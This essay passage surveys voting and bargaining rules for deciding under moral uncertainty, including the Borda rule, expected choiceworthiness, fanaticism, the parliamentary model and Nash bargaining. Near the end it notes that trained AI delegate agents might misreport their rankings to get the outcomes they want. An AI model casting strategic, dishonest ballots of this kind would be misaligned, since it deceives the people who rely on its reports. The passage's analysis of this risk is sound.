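Maskin allows an option ranked between two others to affect how those two are compared, because its position is evidence that the gap between them is large. His argument assumes that an observer has no advance information that distinguishes the options, and he defends this by supposing that society adopts the rule before it knows what the options will be. But someone who is about to decide already knows the options. If B' is B with a few pennies missing, its place just below B doesn't indicate how far B is above A. Maskin's inference therefore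 fails for clones, even when voters have strengths of preference.

The weaker condition alone does not single out Borda either. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) constructs rules for three-party elections that satisfy this condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda.

### Giving each option a size

MacAskill and colleagues amend the Borda rule to deal with option splitting. They start from an example suggested by Graham Oddie, in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing (A), flick a switch that diverts the train so that it kills one person (B), or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track (C).

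| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | B, C, A |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | A, then B and C equally |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | A, B, C |

The Borda rule selects flicking the switch. But suppose Sophie can flick it either to the left or to the right, and every theory ranks the two equally. If these count as two options, the rule selects doing nothing. Duplicating an option hurts it here, because flicking the switch gains no points against its duplicate, while the 60-to-40 win for doing nothing over flicking the switch now counts twice.

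The amendment gives each option a size, or measure, equal to its share of the space of possible acts. The sizes add up to 1, and splitting an option divides its size among the parts. In MacAskill's example, drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of that space than drinking tea with one's left hand tomorrow at 3pm. An option's score from a theory is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If A, B and C each have a size of one third, the two ways of flicking the switch each have a size of one sixth.

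| Option | Original rule, three options | Original rule, switch divided | Amended rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 40 | 60 | 13⅓ |
| B: flick the switch | 50 | 50 for each version | 16⅔ for each version |
| C: push the man | −90 | −160 | −30 |

So the amendment works for exact duplicates. It also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, since sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to a finite total.

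But the verdict now depends on the sizes. Doing nothing beats flicking the switch in a direct vote, so the switch can come out ahead only by doing better against pushing the man. The margins imply that the switch wins if pushing the man has a size above 2/7, or about 29%, and that doing nothing wins if the size is smaller. So Sophie flicks the switch if she gives pushing the man a size of a third, but lets five people die if she gives it a quarter, as she would if she began with four options and treated them equally. MacAskill and colleagues note that unequal sizes would make no difference to their argument. That is true of their claim about splitting, but the sizes do affect what Sophie should do.

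It is hard to see what could determine the right size. The number of ways to push a man off a bridge has no obvious bearing on whether to flick a switch, and Tarsney feared that this kind of irrelevant fact would decide the matter.

The amendment also gives only partial protection against inferior clones. It protects large majorities if the sizes are sensible, but not narrow ones. In the 60-to-40 case, let A have a size of ½ and let B and B' share the other half equally. A then scores 10 and B scores 15, so B still wins. In general, B wins if its inferior versions have a total size greater than A's margin over B as a fraction of the delegates, which is 0.2 here. In the 99-to-1 case, the inferior versions would need a total size above 0.98, which is impossible if A keeps half of the space.

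### Who writes the list

Julia's three verdicts come from the law, but a machine that has to act in unfamiliar situations may need to list its own options, perhaps by having one program propose acts for the delegates to vote on. That program can then determine the result without any change to the credences, the theories or the voting rule. Under the Borda rule, it can help a plan win by also proposing several slightly worse versions of it. Under plurality voting, it can make the leading plan lose by proposing several equally good versions, which split the plan's votes. This can happen unintentionally, because a program that has seen many examples of one kind of act may describe that kind in more detail.

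Pairwise rules make this harder. A new option can displace a Condorcet winner only if most delegates prefer the new option to it, which is at least some reason for the change. But the new option may not be the one that wins. Adding A to a shortlist of B and C changes Jason's choice under Simpson–Kramer from B to C, so someone who wanted C to get the job need only invite A to an interview.

No voting rule can select an option that is missing from the list. If a program left the retrial off Julia's list, plurality, instant-runoff, Borda and every Condorcet method would select acquittal by 65 to 35, even though 69 of the 100 delegates would prefer a retrial.

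## What rankings leave out

Even when it includes every option, a ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of choosing between donating $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, donating $4,999 to it, or bombing a school. A theory that supplied only a ranking could put the three in that order, but it couldn't imply that the second is slightly worse than the first and the third far worse than both. The paper argues that this would be absurd, and that it may never be rational to have any credence in such a theory. On a Borda ballot, the gap in points between the first and second options would equal the gap between the second and third.

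### Voting with amounts

Maximising expected choiceworthiness uses the size of the gaps between options, because it selects the option with the highest credence-weighted average of the choiceworthiness that each theory assigns. The closest voting rule is range voting, in which every voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. If 100 delegates each score the options by the choiceworthiness their own theory assigns, an option's total is 100 times its expected choiceworthiness, so both methods choose the same option. The main difference is that range voting limits the scores, whereas a moral theory may have no highest or lowest level of choiceworthiness.

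MacAskill and colleagues argue for the rule by analogy with doubt about facts. The standard advice to someone unsure of the facts is to weight the value of each outcome by its probability, whether the doubt concerns biology or anything else. They think an exception for morality would be arbitrary.

In one case from the literature, Susan must decide how to use a medicine and has 50% credence that the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. If it doesn't, option A is permissible, B is slightly wrong and C is extremely wrong. If it does, A is extremely wrong, B is slightly wrong and C is permissible. The rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, so the Borda rule gives a three-way tie. But suppose a permissible option counts as 0, a slight wrong as −1 and an extreme wrong as −10. B then has an expected choiceworthiness of −1, while A and C each have −5. B looks like the sensible choice, although Susan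 is certain that it is wrong.

### When one percent decides

The same sensitivity to amounts can give an unlikely theory control of the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway. Human firefighters will arrive in about five minutes. Through an open door on the right, the robot can see a collapsed person in a room that will burn out before then unless it controls the flames. The robot estimates a 50% chance that four residents are still at home behind a closed door on the left. It has time for only one room.

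| Option | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people instead of one. The deontological theory in the example favours the right room because it includes a nearly absolute duty to save someone in immediate danger. The robot goes right, even though the deontological theory has only 1% credence. With only two options, every rule that uses rankings alone would send it left by 99 votes to 1.

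The ratings of the two rooms differ by 9,000 under deontology and by 1 under utilitarianism, so the room deontology favors wins whenever credence in deontology exceeds 1 in 9,001. The utilitarian ratings match the expected number of deaths. On the common scale that Szabo and colleagues assume, abandoning the collapsed person is therefore as bad under this deontology as 10,000 deaths are under utilitarianism. They describe the deontological numbers as a stand-in for the force of an obligation, so the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen to represent it.

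Philosophers call it fanaticism when theories with little credence dominate a decision because they assign it enormous stakes. Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, for any initial theories and options, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking of the options. A rule is Pascalian if this holds for every k, however small. The name refers to Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

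| Rule | Total credence that added theories need to take over |
|---|---|
| Highest mean (expected choiceworthiness) | Any amount, however small |
| Maximin: choose the option whose lowest rating is highest | Any amount, however small |
| Highest k-trimmed mean | Any amount above k |
| Highest median | No amount below one half is enough |

To find an option's trimmed mean, one orders the theories by how they rate it, drops theories from each end up to a total credence of k per end, and takes the mean of the rest. If k is 10%, the robot drops deontology from both calculations, compares −1 with −2 and goes left. The robot also goes left if it uses the median, which trims everything except the middle rating.

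A program that computes the trimmed mean needs to rescale the remaining credences so that they add up to 1. The published formula doesn't do this, though the published worked example does. Suppose three theories with credences of 10%, 10% and 80% rate one option −11, −9.6 and −10, and another −9.4, −9.3 and −9.5. All three prefer the second option, but with k at 10% the formula scores the first option −8 and the second −8.54, because it discards more of the first option's negative ratings.

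The median is immune to extreme values because it ignores the size of the stakes. If one theory has more than half of the credence, the median follows it, however much is at stake for the others. Newberry and Ord objected to this dictatorship by majority in plurality voting. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise, but there is no obvious principle for choosing k, and a theory just below the cut-off can lose all its influence while one just above it keeps all of its own.

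Infinite stakes cause even more trouble. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a little credence in a view that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If that view gives lying an infinitely negative rating, Doug must not lie. But he should also have some credence in a view that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so the rule does not rank one above the other.

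MacAskill and colleagues answer that tiny chances of vast rewards cause the same trouble under ordinary uncertainty, and that the best solution to that problem will probably work for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. One standard solution limits how much any outcome can matter to an agent, but a morally uncertain person cannot impose such a limit on the theories themselves. Under total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy person improves the world as much as the last, so anyone who finds this theory at all credible gives some credence to one without a limit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) instead defends the idea that a tiny chance of something vastly good can be better than a certain but modest benefit.

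### Whether the amounts are comparable

The mean, the trimmed mean and the median all need the theories' ratings to be on a common scale. But the unit of an interval scale is arbitrary, so we can divide the deontological ratings by 10,000, which makes them −1 for the left room and −0.1 for the right. The robot's expected values are then −1 and about −1.98, so it goes left. The fanatical verdict therefore depends on how the two theories' units are matched, which neither theory specifies.

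MacAskill and colleagues show that setting the rate by something the theories agree about can fail, even when the theories are closely related. Utilitarianism counts every year of life equally, while their version of prioritarianism counts the square root of a person's total years, so that extra years matter more for people who have had fewer. In their example, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories agree that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one might seem to be a shared unit.

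The two theories do agree, but their agreement doesn't determine a single exchange rate between their units. If each woman has lived 16 years, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If each has lived 64 years, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals nearly 17 utilitarian units. MacAskill and colleagues get 18 because they round 0.54 to 0.5.

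They nevertheless think that many theories are comparable. For example, killing an animal is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights as humans do than if they don't, and this comparison between two moral views makes intuitive sense. To explain such comparisons, they propose a universal scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of any theory.

Gustafsson replies that a universal scale only moves the problem. Two versions of utilitarianism could then agree about every choice even though everything matters twice as much in the second. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so they don't help us decide how to divide our credence between them. But that division affects how much utilitarianism counts against its rivals. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants exact expected values, though it doesn't undermine rough comparisons like the one about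 animals.

### Giving theories an equal say

Variance normalisation is an intermediate method for theories that have amounts but no common scale. It keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between each theory's ratings and discards the theory's overall scale. One divides each theory's ratings by their standard deviation, so that every theory's ratings have a variance of 1, and then maximises expected choiceworthiness using the rescaled ratings.

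MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally credible theories. The last three columns show the results of averaging the amounts as given, averaging them after rescaling, and using only the ranks.

| Option | T1 | T2 | Average as given | Average after rescaling | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −0.30 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | −0.30 | 0 |

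Averaging the amounts as given selects C, but only because T2's numbers happen to be larger. The Borda rule gives a tie because it does not reflect that both theories rate B nearly as high as their favourite. Variance normalisation takes this into account and selects B.

Lockhart proposed a simpler method, which gives every theory the same highest and lowest rating, as a range-voting ballot does. It would also select B here. MacAskill and colleagues object that it favours theories that divide acts into two extremes. Suppose one theory rates all lies as about equally terrible and everything else as fine, while a form of utilitarianism gives its lowest rating to forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If we match the extremes over all possible acts, a single lie becomes as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Someone with 1% credence in the first theory should then refuse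 to lie to a murderer at the door to save their family. Matching the variances reduces this distortion, because a theory that puts most acts at the extremes has a large variance relative to its range.

They defend equalizing variance on the principle that two theories with the same credence and no common scale should have an equal say. In one geometric argument, they measure a theory's say by how far its ratings are from the nearest uniform set of ratings, since a theory that rates every option the same has no influence on the choice. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories have an equal say in this sense exactly when their variances are equal.

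Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't yet know how credence will be divided among the theories, and we slightly increase one theory's share. The expected result, as measured by that theory, should improve by the same amount whichever theory we chose. Variance normalisation is the only method that achieves this when we use the same rescaled amounts to measure the improvement and to make the choice.

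The Borda rule fits this scheme because all strict rankings of the same options produce Borda scores with the same variance, so rescaling doesn't change the result. Variance normalisation is like the Borda rule, but with each theory's actual gaps between options in place of equal steps. When someone has credence in both ordinal theories and theories that assign amounts, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively combine the two methods by giving the ordinal theories' Borda scores the same variance as the other theories' amounts. Theories that can be compared with each other are rescaled together, which preserves any difference in stakes between them.

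With only two options, however, variance normalisation loses the information it was meant to keep, because any theory that prefers one option rates it +1 and the other −1. The robot's left room scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the right room −0.98, and they would score the same if deontology had rated the rooms −10,000 and −9,999. Baker concludes that normalisation avoids fanaticism only by becoming insensitive to stakes, and does not think the trade is worthwhile. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that if two theories really have no common scale, there is no fact about which has more at stake. This reply is consistent, but it means that high stakes can no longer outweigh a small difference in credence, which was the attraction of their original rule.

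Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to combine equal say with sensitivity to stakes by giving each theory the same number of points to distribute among the options, as in cumulative voting. A theory that rates the options similarly gives them similar shares and hardly affects the outcome. But this works only for theories with a meaningful zero. Ratings of 10, 9 and 0 produce very unequal shares, while 110, 109 and 100, which are equivalent on an interval scale, produce nearly equal ones. If we set each theory's worst option to zero, then in a choice between two options every theory gives all its points to its favourite, and the robot again counts 99 against 1.

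### Worse according to every theory

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that their rule gives consistent choices over time without comparing amounts across theories. Gustafsson's later argument against the rule doesn't compare amounts across theories either. It starts with someone who has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which one. After she reads it, her credence in the theory it supports will be ½ + ε, where ε is less than ¼. If ε is 0.1, her credences will be 60% and 40%. The paper's conclusion also determines which choice she will face.

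| The paper supports | Option | Value according to T1 | Value according to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

In either case, the theory with 60% credence favours Up, so My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalisation all select Up. Plurality and every Condorcet method do too, because there are only two options.

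Before she reads the paper, the chance that T1 is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the 0.5 chance that T1 is true gives a 60% chance that the paper supports T1 if T1 is true. In that case, the expected value according to T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 if she always goes up, and 4 if she always goes down. In general, the two values are 3 + 4ε and 4, so Down is better whenever ε is less than ¼. The figures for T2 are the same by symmetry. She therefore knows in advance that she is following the worse of the two plans, whichever theory is true.

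The choice she faces depends on the argument in the paper, which may seem contrived. In a longer version by Gustafsson, chance selects the choice after she has read the paper. Down is always worth 6 according to both theories, and Up is worth 7 according to one and 1 according to the other. The same rules tell her to go up only when Up is worth 7 according to the theory she now favours. According to each theory, following them has an expected value of 5 + 3ε and always going down has a value of 6, so following them is worse whenever ε is less than ⅓.

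The argument requires theories that assign amounts of value to options, because a ranking alone has no expected value. It therefore doesn't apply to the Borda rule in the setting for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend that rule, where every theory only ranks the options, but it does apply to variance normalisation, which they designed for theories like T1 and T2.

One reply is to choose a complete plan at the start and keep to it. With ε at 0.1, there are four plans.

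| Plan | Expected value according to T1 | Expected value according to T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Always go down | 4 | 4 |
| Up if the paper supports T1, otherwise down | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down if the paper supports T1, otherwise up | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Applied to this table, the Borda rule and variance normalisation both select always going down. My Favourite Theory permits either of the last two plans but not always going up. This removes the problem, but when the time comes to act, she has 60% credence in a theory that favours Up and must still go down because of what she believed before she read the argument. Gustafsson finds it hard to see why that earlier moment should have special authority, or why an option she can no longer reach should affect her choice.

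In reply to an earlier argument of MacAskill's about dominated sequences, MacAskill and colleagues say that the outcome depends on whether a decision-maker foresees her choices and selects the best sequence. Foresight alone doesn't help in this case, because even if she predicts that she will go up, the rule will still require her to do so when she arrives, unless she can commit herself to the best sequence.

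The other reply is to accept an exchange rate between the theories and maximise expected choiceworthiness. Suppose one unit of T2 is worth r units of T1. If the paper supports T1, going up gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3r, so she should go up only if r is below ½. If it supports T2, by the same calculation she should go up only if r is above 2. Since r can't meet both conditions, she won't go up in both cases, and so can't end up with the plan that is worse according to both theories. Gustafsson points out that even an arbitrary rate gives this protection if she never changes it.

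But the choice of rate can determine what she does. If r is ¼, she goes up when the paper supports T1 and down when it supports T2, which is the best plan according to T1 and the worst according to T2. If r is 4, she does the reverse. Using a common scale also exposes her to fanaticism when the stakes are less evenly matched. Gustafsson thinks maximising expected value may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. The only alternative he leaves open is that having credence in more than one moral theory may be irrational.

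## Delegates who bargain or vote tactically

So far, each delegate has only filled in a ballot that matches her theory, and a rule has counted the ballots. Bostrom's delegates also pursue their theories' aims, so they may give up a minor point to win a major one, or vote for something other than their favourite. The outcome then also depends on what they can offer each other.

Bargaining could let delegates take account of stakes without having to compare their theories' units on a common scale. A delegate can give way when her theory has little at stake and hold out when it has a lot.

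### Voting as if by lottery

Under plurality voting, a bloc of 51 delegates has no reason to bargain with the other 49, because it wins every vote anyway. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

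The amounts in the following example come from Ecoffet and Lehman.

| Option | Value according to T1 (51 delegates) | Value according to T2 (49 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 99 | 99 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

Under plurality voting, T1's delegates choose C. Under a lottery without a deal, the outcome is whatever a randomly drawn delegate likes best. C then has a 51% chance, A has 49%, and B has none, so T1's expected value is 51 and T2's is 49. Both do much better by agreeing to vote for B, which then wins for certain.

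However, a lottery can select an option with almost no support. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent that could shut down the internet forever, which only a theory with 0.1% credence favours. If the agent holds a new lottery for every decision, it has a 63% chance of doing this within 1,000 decisions and a 99% chance within 5,000. Holding one lottery at the start, over complete plans, would reduce the danger. But Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice, since many teams may deploy many agents, and every revision of the credences would seem to require another draw.

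Bostrom and Ord had already suggested a way to keep the incentive without the risk. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the parliament actually takes whichever option gets the most votes. In the example above, the delegates still agree on B, which wins by 100 to 0. Newberry and Ord accept that real politicians would eventually see through the deception, but think we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

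A commenter on Bostrom's post objected that the deception can backfire. Suppose eight theories have 11 delegates each. Each theory favours a slightly different option, and all eight consider another option, X, terrible. A ninth theory has 12 delegates and favours X. The delegates expect a lottery, in which X would have a 12% chance whether or not the other 88 delegates united, so those 88 have no reason to unite. They vote for their eight favourites, and X wins with 12 votes to 11 for each of the others, so the decision-maker does something she is 88% sure is terrible.

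This is a serious problem for the device as Bostrom describes it, because a lottery and a plurality count reward different tactics. The 88 might still persuade the other 12 to give up X if they had something to offer in return. Asking for full rankings after the bargaining and comparing the options in pairs would be a more dependable fix, since X would lose to each of the others by 88 to 12.

### Kira's dinner

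Kira's choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry shows how much the result of bargaining depends on the setting. Newberry and Ord say which dishes each theory permits and which ones Kira would enjoy most, but they don't give full rankings, so the rankings below are partly assumed.

| Theory | Delegates | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Pork, linguine, curry |
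| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Linguine, curry, pork |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Curry, linguine, pork |
| No Pork | 20 | Linguine and curry equally, then pork |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine. With these rankings, the linguine is also the Condorcet winner, because it beats the pork pie by 60 to 40 and the curry by 70 to 10, with 20 delegates indifferent between linguine and curry. It also wins under the Borda rule, with 80 points against −40 for each of the other dishes.

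Newberry and Ord think that a bargaining parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. All the delegates outside Human Welfare object strongly to the pork pie, the Animal Welfare delegates also object strongly to the clams, and nobody objects strongly to lentils. Newberry and Ord are judging how the talks would go rather than deriving the result, and it is hard to reproduce if dinner is the only thing on the agenda. Curry is the worst dish according to Human Welfare, so no lottery could be worse for its 40 delegates than agreeing to curry. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates also prefer linguine to curry. Only ten delegates really want curry, and they have nothing to offer the others.

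The 20 No Pork delegates are the ones worth bargaining with, because they don't care which of the other two dishes wins. Suppose they intend to vote for curry, and that Human Welfare values pork at 1, linguine at 0.8 and curry at 0. The lottery would then give pork a 40% chance and the other dishes 30% each, which is worth 0.64 to Human Welfare. If the No Pork delegates switch to linguine in return for Human Welfare's delegates doing the same, linguine has a 90% chance and curry 10%. This is worth 0.72 to Human Welfare and cuts the chance of pork from 40% to zero, so both groups gain from the deal and Kira has the linguine.

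If they fail to make this deal, the count is 40 for pork, 30 for linguine and 30 for curry. Under Bostrom and Ord's device, Kira then eats the pork pie, which 60 delegates rank last. This example repeats the commenter's objection with only three options.

The delegates could settle on curry in at least two ways. First, if other decisions are also on the agenda, the Human Welfare delegates might concede dinner in exchange for votes on something they care about more, since they have little at stake in a single meal. Second, if Kira goes without dinner when the talks fail, the Human Welfare delegates would presumably accept curry to avoid that, while the Animal Welfare delegates might prefer no dinner to clams. Curry would then be the only dish that every theory prefers to no deal.

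Bostrom acknowledged that the model has no rule for setting the agenda. In a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he added that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had not fully specified what this rules out. Kira's parliament shows why that is hard to specify. The No Pork delegates offer to vote for linguine if Human Welfare gives up pork. Since they have no preference between linguine and curry, one could equally call this a threat to vote for curry.

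### When the talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made the bargaining precise by leaving out the voting and borrowing a solution from the mathematician John Nash. They start with a disagreement point, which stands for what happens if there is no deal. For each option, they take each theory's gain over the disagreement point, raise it to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiply the results. The best option is the one with the highest product:

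Product for x = (gain of T1 from x)^(credence in T1) × (gain of T2 from x)^(credence in T2) × …

The options include lotteries, and no theory may end up worse off than at the disagreement point. Multiplying all of one theory's amounts by ten raises every option's product by the same factor, so the theories don't need a common scale. Splitting a theory into identical variants also makes no difference, because the variants' powers add up to the original theory's power.

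The method tends to favour compromises. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. If the disagreement point is 0 for both theories, the third option wins whenever the credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%.

However, theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including the worst available result for each theory, a lottery in which each theory's favourite has a chance equal to the credence in that theory, and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. The first two both rule out Kira choosing curry outright. Under the first, Human Welfare gains nothing from curry, so the product is zero. Under the lottery, curry would leave Human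 Welfare worse off than having no deal.

The disagreement point can also let a very unlikely theory determine the outcome. Say the first theory has 99% credence and values its favourite option at 1 and the alternative at 0, while the second has 1% credence and reverses those values. If failing to agree is worth −1,000 to the first theory but only −0.1 to the second, the solution is the second theory's favourite. The first theory's delegate has so much to lose from disagreement that it accepts any terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than maximising expected choiceworthiness does, but isn't immune to it.

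With only two options, there is little to bargain over. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves describes someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% that it is seriously wrong. With the lottery as the disagreement point, no other act is at least as good for both theories, so she should eat meat with 90% probability. Participants in the LessWrong discussion noticed the same limitation. One suggested adding dummy bills that the parliament would never carry out, so that delegates who cared strongly about the real decision would have something to trade. This would work only if the delegates took the dummy bills seriously.

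More decisions make more compromises possible, but this also creates a problem. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
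|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, she should toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 according to both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which has a value of 9 according to both. This choice follows each theory's recommendation on the question where the stakes are higher according to that theory. But nobody can put every decision of a lifetime into one table, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any smaller grouping is arbitrary.

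Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another objection using the example of James, who is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. Suppose each theory values every pound given to its preferred cause equally. With the worst results as the disagreement point, Nash's solution has James divide the money in proportion to his credences. Many people like this answer, but the solution equally allows him to toss a coin weighted by his credences and give everything to one cause, because each theory expects the same amount of value either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

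Greaves also notes that the method fails if Jenny or James has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. That theory's gain from any deal is zero, so every product is zero and the method can't distinguish between the options. A voting rule avoids this problem because indifferent delegates don't affect the comparison.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which uses the spread of each theory's choiceworthiness values to put the theories on a common scale. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

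### Delegates with budgets

A later proposal gives the delegates resources instead of votes. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explored the idea informally, and *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) developed it into Moral Marketplace Theory. Each delegate owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in her theory. She may spend it as she likes, or make a deal with another delegate if both gain. The disagreement point is therefore the outcome when every delegate spends her share on the option her theory favours most.

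Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with Jane, who is giving away her savings. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which it is bad to bring people into existence and she should fund contraception. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria.

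| Theory | Value of the donation |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 10f − 10c + 3m |
| Anti-natalism | 10c − 10f + 3m |

If each delegate spends half of the money on her favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If the delegates spend it all on malaria nets, the result is worth 3 on both. The Nash bargaining solution is to fund the nets, which neither theory ranks first.

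The proposal specifies what happens without a deal, at least when the decision is about money. It also explains why James might divide his budget, since each delegate owns part of it. But it is harder to apply to other decisions. The choice of whether to push a man in front of a trolley can't be divided among delegates, and Julia can't give each of her three theories a share of a verdict. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat indivisible choices separately.

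They also show that dividing resources can be disastrous when the theories' projects interfere with each other. Ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker is evenly divided between a view that values a canary's life as highly as a giraffe's and one that values it a quarter as highly. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside but drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. Dividing the resources to partly block both shafts kills all the animals.

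| Action | Equal value | Canaries count a quarter | Product of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 162 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each theory half of the bricks produces the worst outcome according to both. If we take this as the disagreement point, the last column ranks the options as Nash's solution does, and blocking neither shaft wins. (Kaczmarek and colleagues value that option at 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of survivors they give, but it wins either way.) The Borda rule ties the first three actions. Bargaining can break the tie because it uses the values that the theories assign to the options, so it can't be used when theories only rank them.

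### Misreporting a ranking

Delegates who can't make deals may still get a better result by misreporting their rankings. If Julia's 31 deontological delegates expect Smith to be convicted under plurality voting, they can vote for a retrial instead of an acquittal. The retrial then wins by 65 to 35. In this case tactical voting corrects a fault in plurality voting, because the retrial is the Condorcet winner.

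No reasonable voting rule entirely removes the temptation to vote tactically. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that use only rankings, always select a single winner and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one voter always decides the result, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

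The Borda rule is especially easy to manipulate, because a delegate can take points from a strong rival option by ranking it last. In the earlier parliament, where 51 delegates rank the options A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, B wins if everyone votes honestly. The table shows what happens when each bloc votes together and may misreport its ranking.

| Ballots of the 51 | Ballots of the 49 | A | B | C | Winner |
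|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 102 | 149 | 49 | B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A (honest) | 102 | 98 | 100 | A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 102 | 49 | 149 | C |
| A, B, C (honest) | C, B, A | 102 | 100 | 98 | A |

The larger bloc can make A win by ranking B last. The smaller bloc can then stop A by ranking C first, and C wins even though all 100 delegates prefer B to C. The larger bloc then has a reason to vote honestly again, and once it does, the smaller bloc has a reason to do the same. In every row, one bloc can do better by changing its vote.

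Newberry and Ord stipulate that delegates don't vote tactically. MacAskill and colleagues set tactical voting aside because the decision-maker fills in every ballot herself. That is a good answer for a person in Julia's position, since a theory is not an agent and has nothing to gain from a false ballot. It also works for a program that calculates each ballot directly from a theory.

A designer can't assume that a machine's delegates will vote honestly if they are agents trained to get results. Such an agent learns to cast whichever votes lead to the outcomes its theory values, even if they don't match the theory's ranking. The designer also can't simply stipulate that the agent believes a lottery decides the vote, since it may learn from experience that the option with the most votes always wins. Whether language-model delegates vote honestly needs to be tested.

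One possible protection is to leave voters unsure which of several rules will be used to count their ballots, because a lie that helps a voter under one rule can hurt the voter under another. Voting theorists have found that this reduces or removes the incentive to misreport in some cases, but not all.

### Trolley problems on a grid

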